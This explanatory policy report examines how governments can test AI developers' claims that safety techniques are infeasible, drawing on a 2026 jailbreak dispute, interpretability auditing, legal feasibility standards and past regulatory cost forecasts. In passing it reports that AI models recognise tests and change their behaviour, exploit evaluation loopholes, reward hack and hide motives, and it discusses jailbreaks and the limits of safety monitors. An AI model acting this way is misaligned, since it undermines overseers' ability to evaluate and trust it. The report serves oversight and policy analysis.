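# How government bodies can independently estimate which AI safety techniques are technically feasible

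## Infeasibility claims and the bodies that have to judge them

Governments have begun to ask developers of advanced AI systems for safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harm from a system, such as a filter on its answers. A developer may reply with an infeasibility claim, which states that it cannot meet the requirement, cannot meet it in time, or can meet it only at too high a cost. The claim may well be correct, but an official judging it has to assess both technical and economic feasibility. Technical feasibility is whether a technique can reach a stated level of performance under stated conditions by a stated date. Economic feasibility is whether the firms the rule covers can bear the cost. Developers hold most of the evidence on both.

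On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the company behind Claude, to cut off access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a method of getting a model past its safety rules. It also said it suspected that perfect jailbreak resistance was "not currently possible" for any provider.

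Testing that statement requires a few technical terms. A model such as Fable 5 consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it answers requests. Training sets those numbers, usually over weeks or months on large clusters of specialised chips. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody uses it. A developer can add a safeguard at either stage. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, which adds little computing to each answer but changes the weights and perhaps other behaviour. Or it can leave the weights alone and attach a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that scores each request or answer for signs of harm and blocks any that score above a threshold. A classifier is quicker to add, but every answer then carries inference overhead, the extra computing the safeguard needs as a share of normal use. Making the classifier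 stricter stops more attacks but also causes more false refusals, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. A classifier that wrongly blocks one harmless request in 200 will block 5,000 in every million.

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a safeguard fail. A red team can prove that a weakness exists by finding one, but if it fails, officials learn only that those testers found nothing with the methods and time they had.

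An official could then examine Anthropic's sentence term by term. Perfect resistance means that no attacker ever succeeds. Few rules would require that, so it is more useful to ask what lower level of resistance the safeguard can reach. Anthropic described one such level. It reported that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, red-teamed Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak, a general method that gets a model past its safety rules across many requests. The official would want to know what access and skills those testers had. Anthropic also wrote that many users complained of over-broad safeguards, which suggests that some of the resistance came from refusing harmless requests, so any figure for blocked attacks should appear with one for false refusals. The official would also need to know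 what date "currently" refers to. Finally, a claim about "any provider" covers more than Anthropic can observe, since a company sees its rivals' systems mostly from the outside.

The dispute ended without anybody settling the general claim. The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). By then Fable 5 had a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it blocks the technique at issue "in over 99% of cases". Perfect resistance may still be out of reach, but Anthropic met a much narrower demand within nineteen days. If the classifier misses one attempt in a hundred and attempts are independent, somebody who automates a hundred tries has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real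 attempts are rarely independent, and a developer can ban an account that keeps trying, so the true risk may be far lower. The official would still have to know whether a requirement applies to the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attackers who eventually succeed.

### Five kinds of claim

"Infeasible" can mean at least five different things, and evidence that defeats one of them may leave the others standing.

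| Kind of claim | What the developer asserts | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No technique could do it, whatever the budget | A proof or general argument, and the assumptions behind it |
| Not yet demonstrated | Nobody has done it at the required level | A working demonstration under the rule's conditions |
| Possible but harmful to the product | It works, and makes the system worse for ordinary users | False refusals, delay and lost ability, with the safeguard on and off |
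| Too slow to introduce | It works, but not by the deadline | Engineering schedules, and the time that similar changes took |
| Too costly | It works, at a price the firms cannot bear | Inference overhead, staff time, lost revenue |

Claims that something is impossible in principle are the strongest, but they tend to be narrower than they sound. For example, a filter that examines one conversation at a time cannot recognise a harmful project that somebody has divided among many accounts if each piece looks harmless alone. The argument is sound, but it applies only to filters of that design, not to a system that links related accounts. Officials assessing such an argument should therefore look for the assumption that another design would remove.

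Anthropic's sentence, qualified by "suspect" and "currently", is a claim that nobody has yet demonstrated something. One success would refute such a claim, but confirming it is much harder, because the lack of a demonstration may reflect either a real obstacle or the absence of a reason to pay for the attempt. It therefore matters who has tried and how seriously.

When a safeguard works but makes the product worse, the disagreement about it is only partly technical. Engineers can measure how many harmless requests a classifier blocks at each threshold, but someone must still judge how many of these blocks society should accept in exchange for fewer successful attacks. The developer has a stake in that judgement but no special authority to make it.

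Objections about time and cost overlap, since a firm can often shorten a schedule by spending more. The nineteen days in June are a useful data point, but a slightly risky one to generalize from. Anthropic had two models offline at the time, and an official would be unwise to expect the same pace from a firm whose product is still on sale, or for a safeguard that requires new training rather than just a new classifier.

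### What the developer knows, and why it is not neutral

The developer has the model's weights, training records, usage logs and financial accounts. Outsiders usually reach the model through its public interface, with the safeguards on. They can attack a safeguard that way, but they cannot easily see what the model would do without it or how much computing the safeguard uses. The developer also knows about its failed experiments. A firm that has tried four versions of a classifier has some idea whether the obstacle was fundamental or could be solved with another month's work, while an official may see only the version that was released.

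This knowledge comes from a firm with a stake in the answer, because the firm would also pay to meet the requirement. It chooses which experiments to run and has little reason to spend money showing that an expensive obligation is achievable, so the evidence can lean towards infeasibility even if nobody has said anything false. But a firm whose safeguards are ahead of its rivals' may gain from a rule that demands them, and may then make the task sound easier than it is. In the June statement, Anthropic both suspected that perfection was out of reach and described its safeguards as substantially more effective than those of any model deployed before. Both remarks suited Anthropic's position, though they may also be true.

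Some of the information the official lacks is secret and could be obtained through a legal power to demand documents, but some of it nobody has. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI, starting from the premise that oversight works only if overseers can evaluate for themselves what they oversee. COMPAS, a statistical tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is at one end of the comparison. Its workings are a trade secret, so disclosure would largely solve the problem. Recent advanced models that detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour are at the other end, and in Rost's account this difficulty persists even with full access to weights and training logs. Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgements on six cases, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses. The point about testing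 has broader support from the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, which found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Where that happens, the developer also lacks some of the information, so its confidence about what a safeguard achieves deserves less weight, whether it says the safeguard works or that it doesn't.

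Developers also have good arguments. They know how the parts of their systems interact, and an official who has read a promising paper may not. A technique that works on a small research model can fail on a commercial model many times larger, which is hard to appreciate from outside. A filter that performs well on a fixed set of test questions also has to keep performing as attackers adapt to it. A requirement may also be achievable but hardly worth achieving. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the June jailbreak and reported that it had found a few minor software vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could find without a bypass. An official could check that last claim without Anthropic's help by giving those models the same task.

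The government can also withhold information. Its letter of 12 June gave no specific details of its concern, so Anthropic had to work out what it had supposedly failed to prevent. A developer can hardly estimate carefully whether it can meet a demand that the government hasn't specified.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Believing every infeasibility claim leaves people exposed to that harm, while dismissing every claim fairly reliably entrenches ineffective measures.

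### Who has to judge

Rost compares official bodies using a test of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens. Its three conditions are that somebody can observe what the firm does, that a competent body can make the firm justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration meets all three for medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers have to show that a device is safe and effective before they sell it, and the agency can order label changes, issue recalls and withdraw authorisation. For the most capable general-purpose models, only one of the four bodies below comes close to meeting all three conditions.

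The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests advanced models, often before their release. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot delay a launch or require developers to hand over models or documents, and it depends on their consent for access. With that consent, it helped red-team Fable 5. AISI can therefore gather first-hand evidence on whether a safeguard withstands attack, but it cannot obtain the same evidence from a company that refuses access.

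Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI. According to *Careers at CAISSI*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre is a research unit that reports to NIST's director, within the Department of Commerce, and leading companies voluntarily work with it on evaluations before release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a remit that covers voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards, and unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of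 American technology by foreign governments, which gives the centre a policy interest in some of the disputes it might have to judge. Much of its testing measures what models can do. The agent security team, which assesses jailbreaks and carries out red-teaming, comes closest to testing whether safeguards work.

The US government can compel AI developers to act, even though CAISSI has no legal power to do so. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary pre-release review of "covered frontier models" (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called it an important step (Fortune, 2026). Ten days later, the government issued a mandatory directive on Fable 5 under export control law. The Department of Commerce therefore houses CAISSI, which can only ask developers to cooperate, and also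 administers export controls that can take a model off the market within hours. A feasibility estimate from CAISSI would be most useful just before the department uses those controls.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, applies the EU AI Act to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It is the only one of the four bodies with legal powers over developers, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission may require documents and information. The Office may evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm. For an evaluation, the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It may then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the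 model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September 2026 the EU told AI companies that they must prove their compliance on safety to operate there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. A developer that tells the Commission a safety technique is infeasible is therefore offering a defence, and the Commission can ask to see the documents behind it. However, the enforcement powers are only four months old, and inspections will be of little use without people who can interpret the findings.

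The US Department of Energy has seventeen national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge, and contractors run nearly all of them. The laboratories have no authority over AI developers, but they have very large computers and scientists with clearance for secret weapons work, and other agencies can commission research from them. Since CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Department of Energy on methods, the laboratories are arguably the natural place for a test that involves classified knowledge, such as whether a filter stops questions about nuclear weapons design.

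### The White House Accord

The most recent American commitments come from the companies themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Supporters called it "morally binding", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mentions that federal legislation could follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

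The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The controls are supposed to monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as the White House put it (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

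These standards could become useful evidence. A company that has adopted a control will find it awkward to call the same control infeasible when a government proposes to require it, and if one signatory's minimum is stricter than the rest, the others will have to explain why theirs are weaker. Companies can foresee this, which is a reason to expect modest minimums. Officials would also need to see the standards and the test results behind them. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline, so the standards may be in place for some time before any outsider has checked them.

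## Turning the claim into a question that can be tested

The White House wants the signatories' controls to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". No engineer could say whether that is feasible, because the phrase doesn't specify which systems count, who must consider the access unexpected, or how often a control may fail. One company could claim that it already complies and another that compliance is impossible, and an official could disprove neither claim. Many infeasibility claims are just as vague. Before gathering evidence, the official has to rewrite the claim so that a test could show it to be false.

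### The specification

Suppose a developer says that screening out requests for help with biological weapons "would make our service unusable". This claim and the figures below are illustrative, but a specification for any such claim needs all six entries.

| Entry | What to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The method, or only the result if developers may choose the method | A classifier that screens requests and answers |
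| Performance threshold | How well it must work, counting both missed attacks and false refusals | Blocks at least 95% of harmful requests, and at most 1 harmless biology question in 1,000 |
| Test conditions | Who tests, with what material, access and time | Unpublished requests, plus 500 hours of red-teaming by outsiders |
| Firms covered | Every developer, the typical one or only the largest | Developers with more than 10 million monthly users |
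| Date | When the technique must work in the product, not just in the laboratory | Twelve months after the rule takes effect |
| Cost ceiling | The most a firm should have to spend | Inference overhead of 5% |

A developer that still objects is now saying that no classifier can reach those figures, for those firms, by that date and at that cost. The official can ask which of these terms it objects to and what value it could accept instead. The disagreement is about money if the developer could accept an overhead of 9%, and about the schedule if it could catch 90% of harmful requests by the deadline and 95% a year later. A developer that cannot name any acceptable value may be claiming that the requirement is impossible to meet in principle, and it should give an argument for that.

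The two figures in the performance threshold have to hold for the same classifier at the same setting, since a firm could reach either one alone by blocking everything or nothing. The threshold also determines how large the test must be. If a classifier wrongly blocks a share p of harmless requests, the chance that n independent harmless requests all get through is (1 − p)^n, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/p. Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore need about 3,000 harmless requests with none wrongly blocked. A clean run of 100 would only show that the rate is below about 3%. Such a test can also fail a good classifier, because one that wrongly blocks 1 request in 2,000 meets the threshold but would block at least one of the 3,000 about 78% of the time. A larger sample with a small allowance for errors makes this less likely. Both sides should agree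 on the numbers before the test, because afterwards each will know which choice favours it.

A rule that names a method is easier for a developer to challenge than one that names only a result. If the rule requires a classifier, the developer only has to show that classifiers fail. If it names only a result, the developer has to show that every available method fails, although the official then has to show that at least one can work.

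### What the law requires, and of whom

A specification states what a technique must achieve. The governing statute determines who must prove that developers can achieve it and how strong the proof must be. Legislators have worded these requirements quite differently.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers, the firms that put AI systems on the market, to mark any audio, images, video or text their systems generate so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must work reliably, survive changes to the content and be compatible with other providers' systems "as far as this is technically feasible". What counts as feasible depends partly on the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This makes cost part of technical feasibility, though officials would do better to consider the two separately. The qualification also seems to apply only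 to how well the marking works, so it gives a provider little excuse for not marking at all. The article doesn't assign a burden of proof or set a degree of certainty. Since the duty falls on providers, one that relies on the qualification will in practice have to support it with evidence, though an authority that wanted to fine the firm would presumably have to establish the breach. The Commission turned to outside experts to work out what the phrase means in practice.

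American workplace law has a much more developed answer. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. It gave industries between one and ten years to meet the new limit through ventilation, enclosure and better working practices, without relying on respirators. Industry groups said they could not do it. The leading judgment is *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of the standard.

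Under *Marshall*, OSHA has the initial burden of proof. On technology, it only has to show a "reasonable possibility" that the typical firm can develop and install controls that meet the limit in most of its operations. It may point to technology already in use, or to technology that has been conceived and that industry could refine and distribute before the deadline. It need not identify the single device that will work. On cost, it must make a reasonable estimate and show that the expense probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if some marginal firms fail. Judges check only that OSHA had substantial evidence and explained its reasoning. If OSHA meets its burden, a firm that it cites for a violation can still argue that a particular operation cannot comply, or even that the standard has proved infeasible for the whole industry, but the burden of proof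 is then on the firm.

The same court had demanded more of the government in a 1973 ruling on car emissions, and even the *Marshall* test required a lot of work. The judges sent the feasibility findings for several industries back to OSHA. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Lead* (1981) revised the agency's reasons and amended the wording on compliance to match the judgment. Six industries were still contesting the findings before the D.C. Circuit in 1991, thirteen years after the rule.

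Textile manufacturers also argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that OSHA's limit on cotton dust had to reflect a reasonable relationship between its costs and benefits. In 1981 the Court rejected this argument and read "feasible" as "capable of being done".

The court in *Marshall* also faced a problem that arises under Article 50(2). OSHA's earlier standards had required employers to install only "feasible" controls, and the judges wondered how such a standard could ever be infeasible. They decided to presume that the set limit was achievable, so a firm had to try to meet it before it could plead impossibility. The lead standard left out the word "feasible", and the Lead Industries Association argued that OSHA therefore had to prove feasibility for every workplace. The court disagreed, because employers could still use respirators where other controls were insufficient. But it conceded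 that nobody can judge a standard "until we know exactly what it expects of employers". A European provider that must do whatever is technically feasible similarly lacks a clear requirement until somebody sets a level that authorities will presume to be achievable.

British law puts the burden of proof on the firm from the start. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, part of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner, and the Board argued that shoring up all its roadways would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held in 1949 that "reasonably practicable" covers less than what is physically possible. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, before any accident happens. It has a defence only if it shows that the risk was insignificant compared with the sacrifice, a "gross disproportion" between the two. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 keeps the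 burden on the employer, who must show that the defence is more likely than not correct.

No statute defines how large a gross disproportion is. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and between 2 and 10 for risks to the public. With a factor of 3, a firm would have to adopt a safeguard that costs £5 million a year and prevents harm worth £2 million, even though an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it. The method works best where accident records give a reasonable estimate of the harm. Estimates of the harm from a model that helps somebody make a weapon could easily differ by a factor of a thousand, in which case the choice between 3 and 10 hardly matters.

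"State of the art" clauses use existing knowledge or practice as the benchmark. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation facing a claim for damages over a data breach has to prove that its security was appropriate. It is difficult to decide whose knowledge or practice should set the benchmark. German law distinguishes three standards: the rules that most practitioners accept, the most advanced methods with a practical track record, and the latest state of science and technology. In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, Germany's Constitutional Court explained that under the strictest standard, an authority must refuse a licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet provide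 it. A developer under such a rule would gain nothing by proving that a necessary precaution was infeasible, since that would keep its product off the market.

| Test | Who has to prove it | Certainty needed | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As far as this is technically feasible" (Article 50(2)) | Not stated; in practice largely the provider | Not stated | One factor among several |
| "Feasible" (*Marshall*) | The agency first, then any firm seeking relief | A reasonable possibility for the typical firm in most operations | Must not threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure |
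| "Reasonably practicable" (*Edwards*) | The firm | More likely than not | A defence only if grossly disproportionate to the risk |
| "State of the art" | Varies; under the GDPR, the organisation defending its security | Varies with the level of knowledge the clause refers to | Varies; under the GDPR, one factor |

### An example: auditing a model's internal workings

A developer might tell a government that "auditing a model's internal workings is infeasible". Interpretability is the field that studies what happens inside a model between the request and the answer. During this process, the model produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that carry its intermediate results but mean nothing to a human reader. "Auditing" them could mean explaining the whole mechanism or extracting enough information to catch particular problems.

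Anthropic's interpretability team spent years seeking a complete account of the mechanism. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that this had proven difficult, and that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Because two such well-equipped teams changed course, a rule demanding a complete account within a year or two would probably fail. Their decisions are weaker evidence about what is possible in the long run, since Lindsey also attributes the change to the urgency of present problems. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less.

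Some researchers are more optimistic. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence. Many researchers had concluded that networks mix unrelated concepts together, so people must train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts before they can study anything. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing in one early image model to ordinary design problems. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% of them are with later architectural improvements. The essay extends this claim to most neurons in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, calls it a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give it some practical support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that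 single neurons in openly available models generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These findings don't amount to a complete account, but they are a reason for officials to hesitate before recording a verdict of "impossible".

The narrower kind of audit already exists. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. They measure this as the share of variance explained, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. Their tools reached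 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method before releasing its model Claude Opus 4.6. An early version had sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions led the team to faulty training data. The tool also found signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned the suspicion. The tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Nobody can directly observe what a model suspects, but the measure fell, as expected, when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic.

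The descriptions also contain false statements at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details. In one evaluation, the tool detected less awareness of testing than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 positions in a very long answer. Consistent with these results, Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

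The amount of computing required matters here too. The part that writes the descriptions has the same architecture as the model under study, so each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes needs roughly as much computing as a token of the original answer. At 100 tokens per description, describing 50 positions in a 5,000-token answer would roughly double the computing. That is tolerable for an audit of a few hundred transcripts, but if a product limits the extra computing to 5%, the monitor could examine only about one answer in twenty. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations directly, needs far less computing but detects only what its developers trained it to detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming the measure of success instead of doing its task.

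The developer's claim is therefore right or wrong depending on what the government had asked for.

| Requirement | Is "infeasible" correct in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Explain completely how the model produces its answers | Yes, for any near deadline |
| Before release, check a sample of test transcripts for unspoken awareness of testing | No; Anthropic has done it |
| Monitor internal activity during use, alongside other safeguards | No for Anthropic; other firms' costs and schedules need checking |
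| Rely on internal monitoring as the main safeguard | Yes, at present |

The legal test could still change the result for the pre-release check. Under *Marshall*, an agency could cite Anthropic's audits and the training code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released to argue that the typical large developer could adopt the method in time. Under the British test, a developer would have to prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. A clause about the generally acknowledged state of the art might give the developer a better defence, because the method dates only from May 2026 and a court could doubt that the field has accepted it yet.

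### Faults to look for

A threshold of perfection is the easiest fault to spot. The Lead Industries Association relied on a version of it in *Marshall*. OSHA had conceded that some jobs, such as maintenance in smelters, could not meet the limit without respirators, and the association argued that this concession made the standard invalid. The D.C. Circuit answered that infeasibility in a few isolated operations does not undermine a general finding of feasibility. Likewise, a developer that produces one successful jailbreak, or one false description from an interpretability tool, has shown only that the technique is imperfect. For a few harms, though, a single failure may be bad enough to justify a permitted failure rate close to zero, and then the developer's claim may well be correct.

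Definitions can also shift during an argument, sometimes innocently. A company may say that it monitors its models' reasoning, meaning the text they write while they work, and later say that nobody can monitor reasoning, meaning the activations. Governments do this as well. OSHA proposed a limit of 100 micrograms, held hearings mainly on that figure, and then adopted 50. The court allowed OSHA to infer that 50 was feasible from evidence about 100, but it also said that the agency's thin data gave the industry its strongest argument against any part of the standard. Officials can guard against such shifts by dating each version of the specification and asking for a new answer whenever an entry changes.

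Outsiders find it harder to notice when a developer presents a claim about one method as a claim about all of them. In earlier research, AI agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as that model, and failed with one trained without the incriminating documents. Those results did not show that auditors need the developer's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave their own tool to agents investigating the same kind of model, and the agents could find its hidden motive without that data, although the tool still required access to the weights. Officials should therefore ask a developer which methods it tried, what it spent on each and why it stopped. The lead smelters would have had few methods to list. OSHA found that they had relied on respirators and medical monitoring of workers, and had neglected controls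 as basic as vacuum sweeping and exhaust ventilation.

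## How past claims of cost and infeasibility turned out

Once a developer's objection is specific enough to test, an official can compare it with older ones. For decades, industries have told governments that proposed rules would be impossible to meet or ruinously expensive. In a few dozen cases, researchers later checked what firms did and what they paid. Their studies compare cost estimates made before a rule took effect (ex ante) with costs measured afterwards (ex post). On the whole, the rules cost less than expected, but the margin is harder to interpret than the best-known cases suggest, and some of the objections turned out to be right.

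### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC, the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation, from vinyl chloride gas. In January 1974 B. F. Goodrich, the largest American producer of PVC, told officials that three workers from its Louisville plant had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. The industry's standard for workplace air was then 500 parts per million (ppm), according to *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling on the dispute that followed. In April OSHA imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm. Within days, an industry-sponsored study found the same cancer in mice at 50 ppm. In May OSHA proposed a permanent limit of "no detectable level", as measured by a method sensitive to about 1 ppm.

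Producers said they could not comply with the proposal. *Electronic Packaging and Production*, a trade magazine, reported in *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened* (August 1974) that the Society of the Plastics Industry, the producers' trade association, thought the proposal would make it virtually impossible for plants to operate. Raymond Abramowitz of Hooker Chemical testified that his company's technical experts agreed, and predicted at least 50,000 job losses. His testimony appears in the Cry Wolf Project's *Quote*, on an advocacy site.

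The association had also hired the consultants Arthur D. Little, who estimated possible losses of 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65–90 billion of production a year. These estimates assumed that every PVC plant in the country would shut down immediately and that other materials would replace hardly any of the PVC. Whether the rule would close every plant was the point in dispute. The large gap between $90 billion and the eventual cost is therefore almost no evidence of how well the industry could estimate compliance costs.

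The industry's counter-proposal was more informative. It offered a daily average of 10 ppm, with a ceiling of 25 ppm, from October 1976. So the producers accepted that they could cut exposure to a fiftieth of the old standard within about two years, and the disagreement was about going from 10 ppm to 1 ppm.

OSHA realised during the hearings that it needed more facts, and hired another consultant, Foster D. Snell. Snell concluded that vinyl chloride makers could get down to an average of 2–5 ppm and PVC plants to 10–15 ppm. Below those levels it saw "significant engineering uncertainty or infeasibility". It estimated that reaching 2–5 ppm would raise the price of vinyl chloride from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound, or about 4%, while reaching "no detectable level" would raise it to 12.71 cents, or about 72%. Snell got its information mainly from plant visits and the industry, so its agreement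 with the producers is weaker confirmation than it looks. Few outsiders had a chance to check its figures, because it submitted them after the hearings had closed.

The final rule, issued in October 1974, set an average limit of 1 ppm over eight hours and allowed up to 5 ppm for periods of no more than 15 minutes. OSHA admitted in its *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) that no manufacturer had yet reached 1 ppm, but none had installed all the available controls either, so every forecast, including its own, was partly a matter of judgement. It expected plants to meet the limit eventually, for most jobs most of the time. Its best evidence was how quickly exposure had recently fallen. Goodrich had testified that the average in several of its plants dropped from 35–40 ppm early in the year to 12–13 ppm by the summer.

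The producers sued and lost. The Second Circuit wrote that they needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities", and pointed out that they had made similar predictions about the 50 ppm limit and then made vast improvements within weeks. The court also reasoned that the rule let firms use respirators where engineering fell short, so a plant could comply without getting its air down to 1 ppm.

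Plants complied largely by applying ordinary measures thoroughly. *PVC makers move to mop up monomer emissions* (*Chemical Engineering*, another trade magazine, November 1975) describes the work. Firms tightened flanges and replaced threaded pipe joints that leaked. They bought bigger reactors, since one large vessel has about half as many places to leak as two small ones. They cleaned the vessels with high-pressure water instead of sending workers inside to chip off the residue. A Japanese firm had already used a non-stick wall coating commercially for five years, and Union Carbide had been washing reactors with solvent for about ten. Much of what the industry needed was therefore in use somewhere before anybody called the limit impossible. By November 1975, operators of the larger and newer plants claimed to be under 1 ppm in most normal operation, though not during breakdowns or maintenance.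 Some older plants were struggling, and Uniroyal had announced that it would close one in Ohio because of the expense of meeting workplace and environmental standards.

*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment two decades later, found that the industry had complied fully within 18 months, although the rule had allowed up to seven years. OSHA never published its own cost estimate, but its consultant put the cost at around $1 billion. A later survey of producers put actual spending at $228–278 million, about a quarter as much. The one important innovation that nobody had foreseen was a process for stripping leftover gas out of the finished resin. It reached the market within a year of the rule, raised productivity, and earned its developers licence fees.

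Heckman (1981), the industry's lawyer, argued in *Regulatory Status of Polyvinyl Chloride, 1980* that OSHA had made the rule feasible by changing it between the proposal and the final version. OSHA replaced "no detectable level" with an average of 1 ppm, and heavy respirators fed by air hoses with light cartridge masks. Without those changes, he thought, the industry might have had to shut down as it had predicted. He has a point, because no plant ever had to meet the original proposal, so nobody knows whether the industry was right about it. But the producers also fought the final rule as infeasible, and they were wrong about that. By Heckman's own account, they said 10 ppm was the lowest level they could live with, and he conceded that the industry "would have to surprise itself" to reach 1 ppm.

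### Comparing estimates with outcomes

Sulphur dioxide is the other case that people cite most. In 1990 Congress capped emissions from American power stations and let their owners trade permits to emit. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) reports that early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits were trading at about $150 when the paper was written. Scrubbers, which remove the gas from smoke, caught about 95% of it instead of the expected 80–85%. Some power stations also found that they could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal in boilers where engineers had expected a limit of 5%. But part of the gap arose because railway deregulation and other outside changes would have removed about two million tons of emissions even without the law, which left firms less to cut.

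Famous cases became well known because the forecasts were badly wrong, so a fairer test needs a set of rules chosen for other reasons. The Office of Technology Assessment examined eight OSHA rules, most of them controversial.

| Rule and industry examined | Estimate beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974), producers | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust (1978), textile mills | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
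| Lead (1978), scrap smelters | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million, since most plants did not install the controls |
| Ethylene oxide (1984), hospitals | $24 million a year | Modestly more |
| Formaldehyde (1987), metal foundries | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year |
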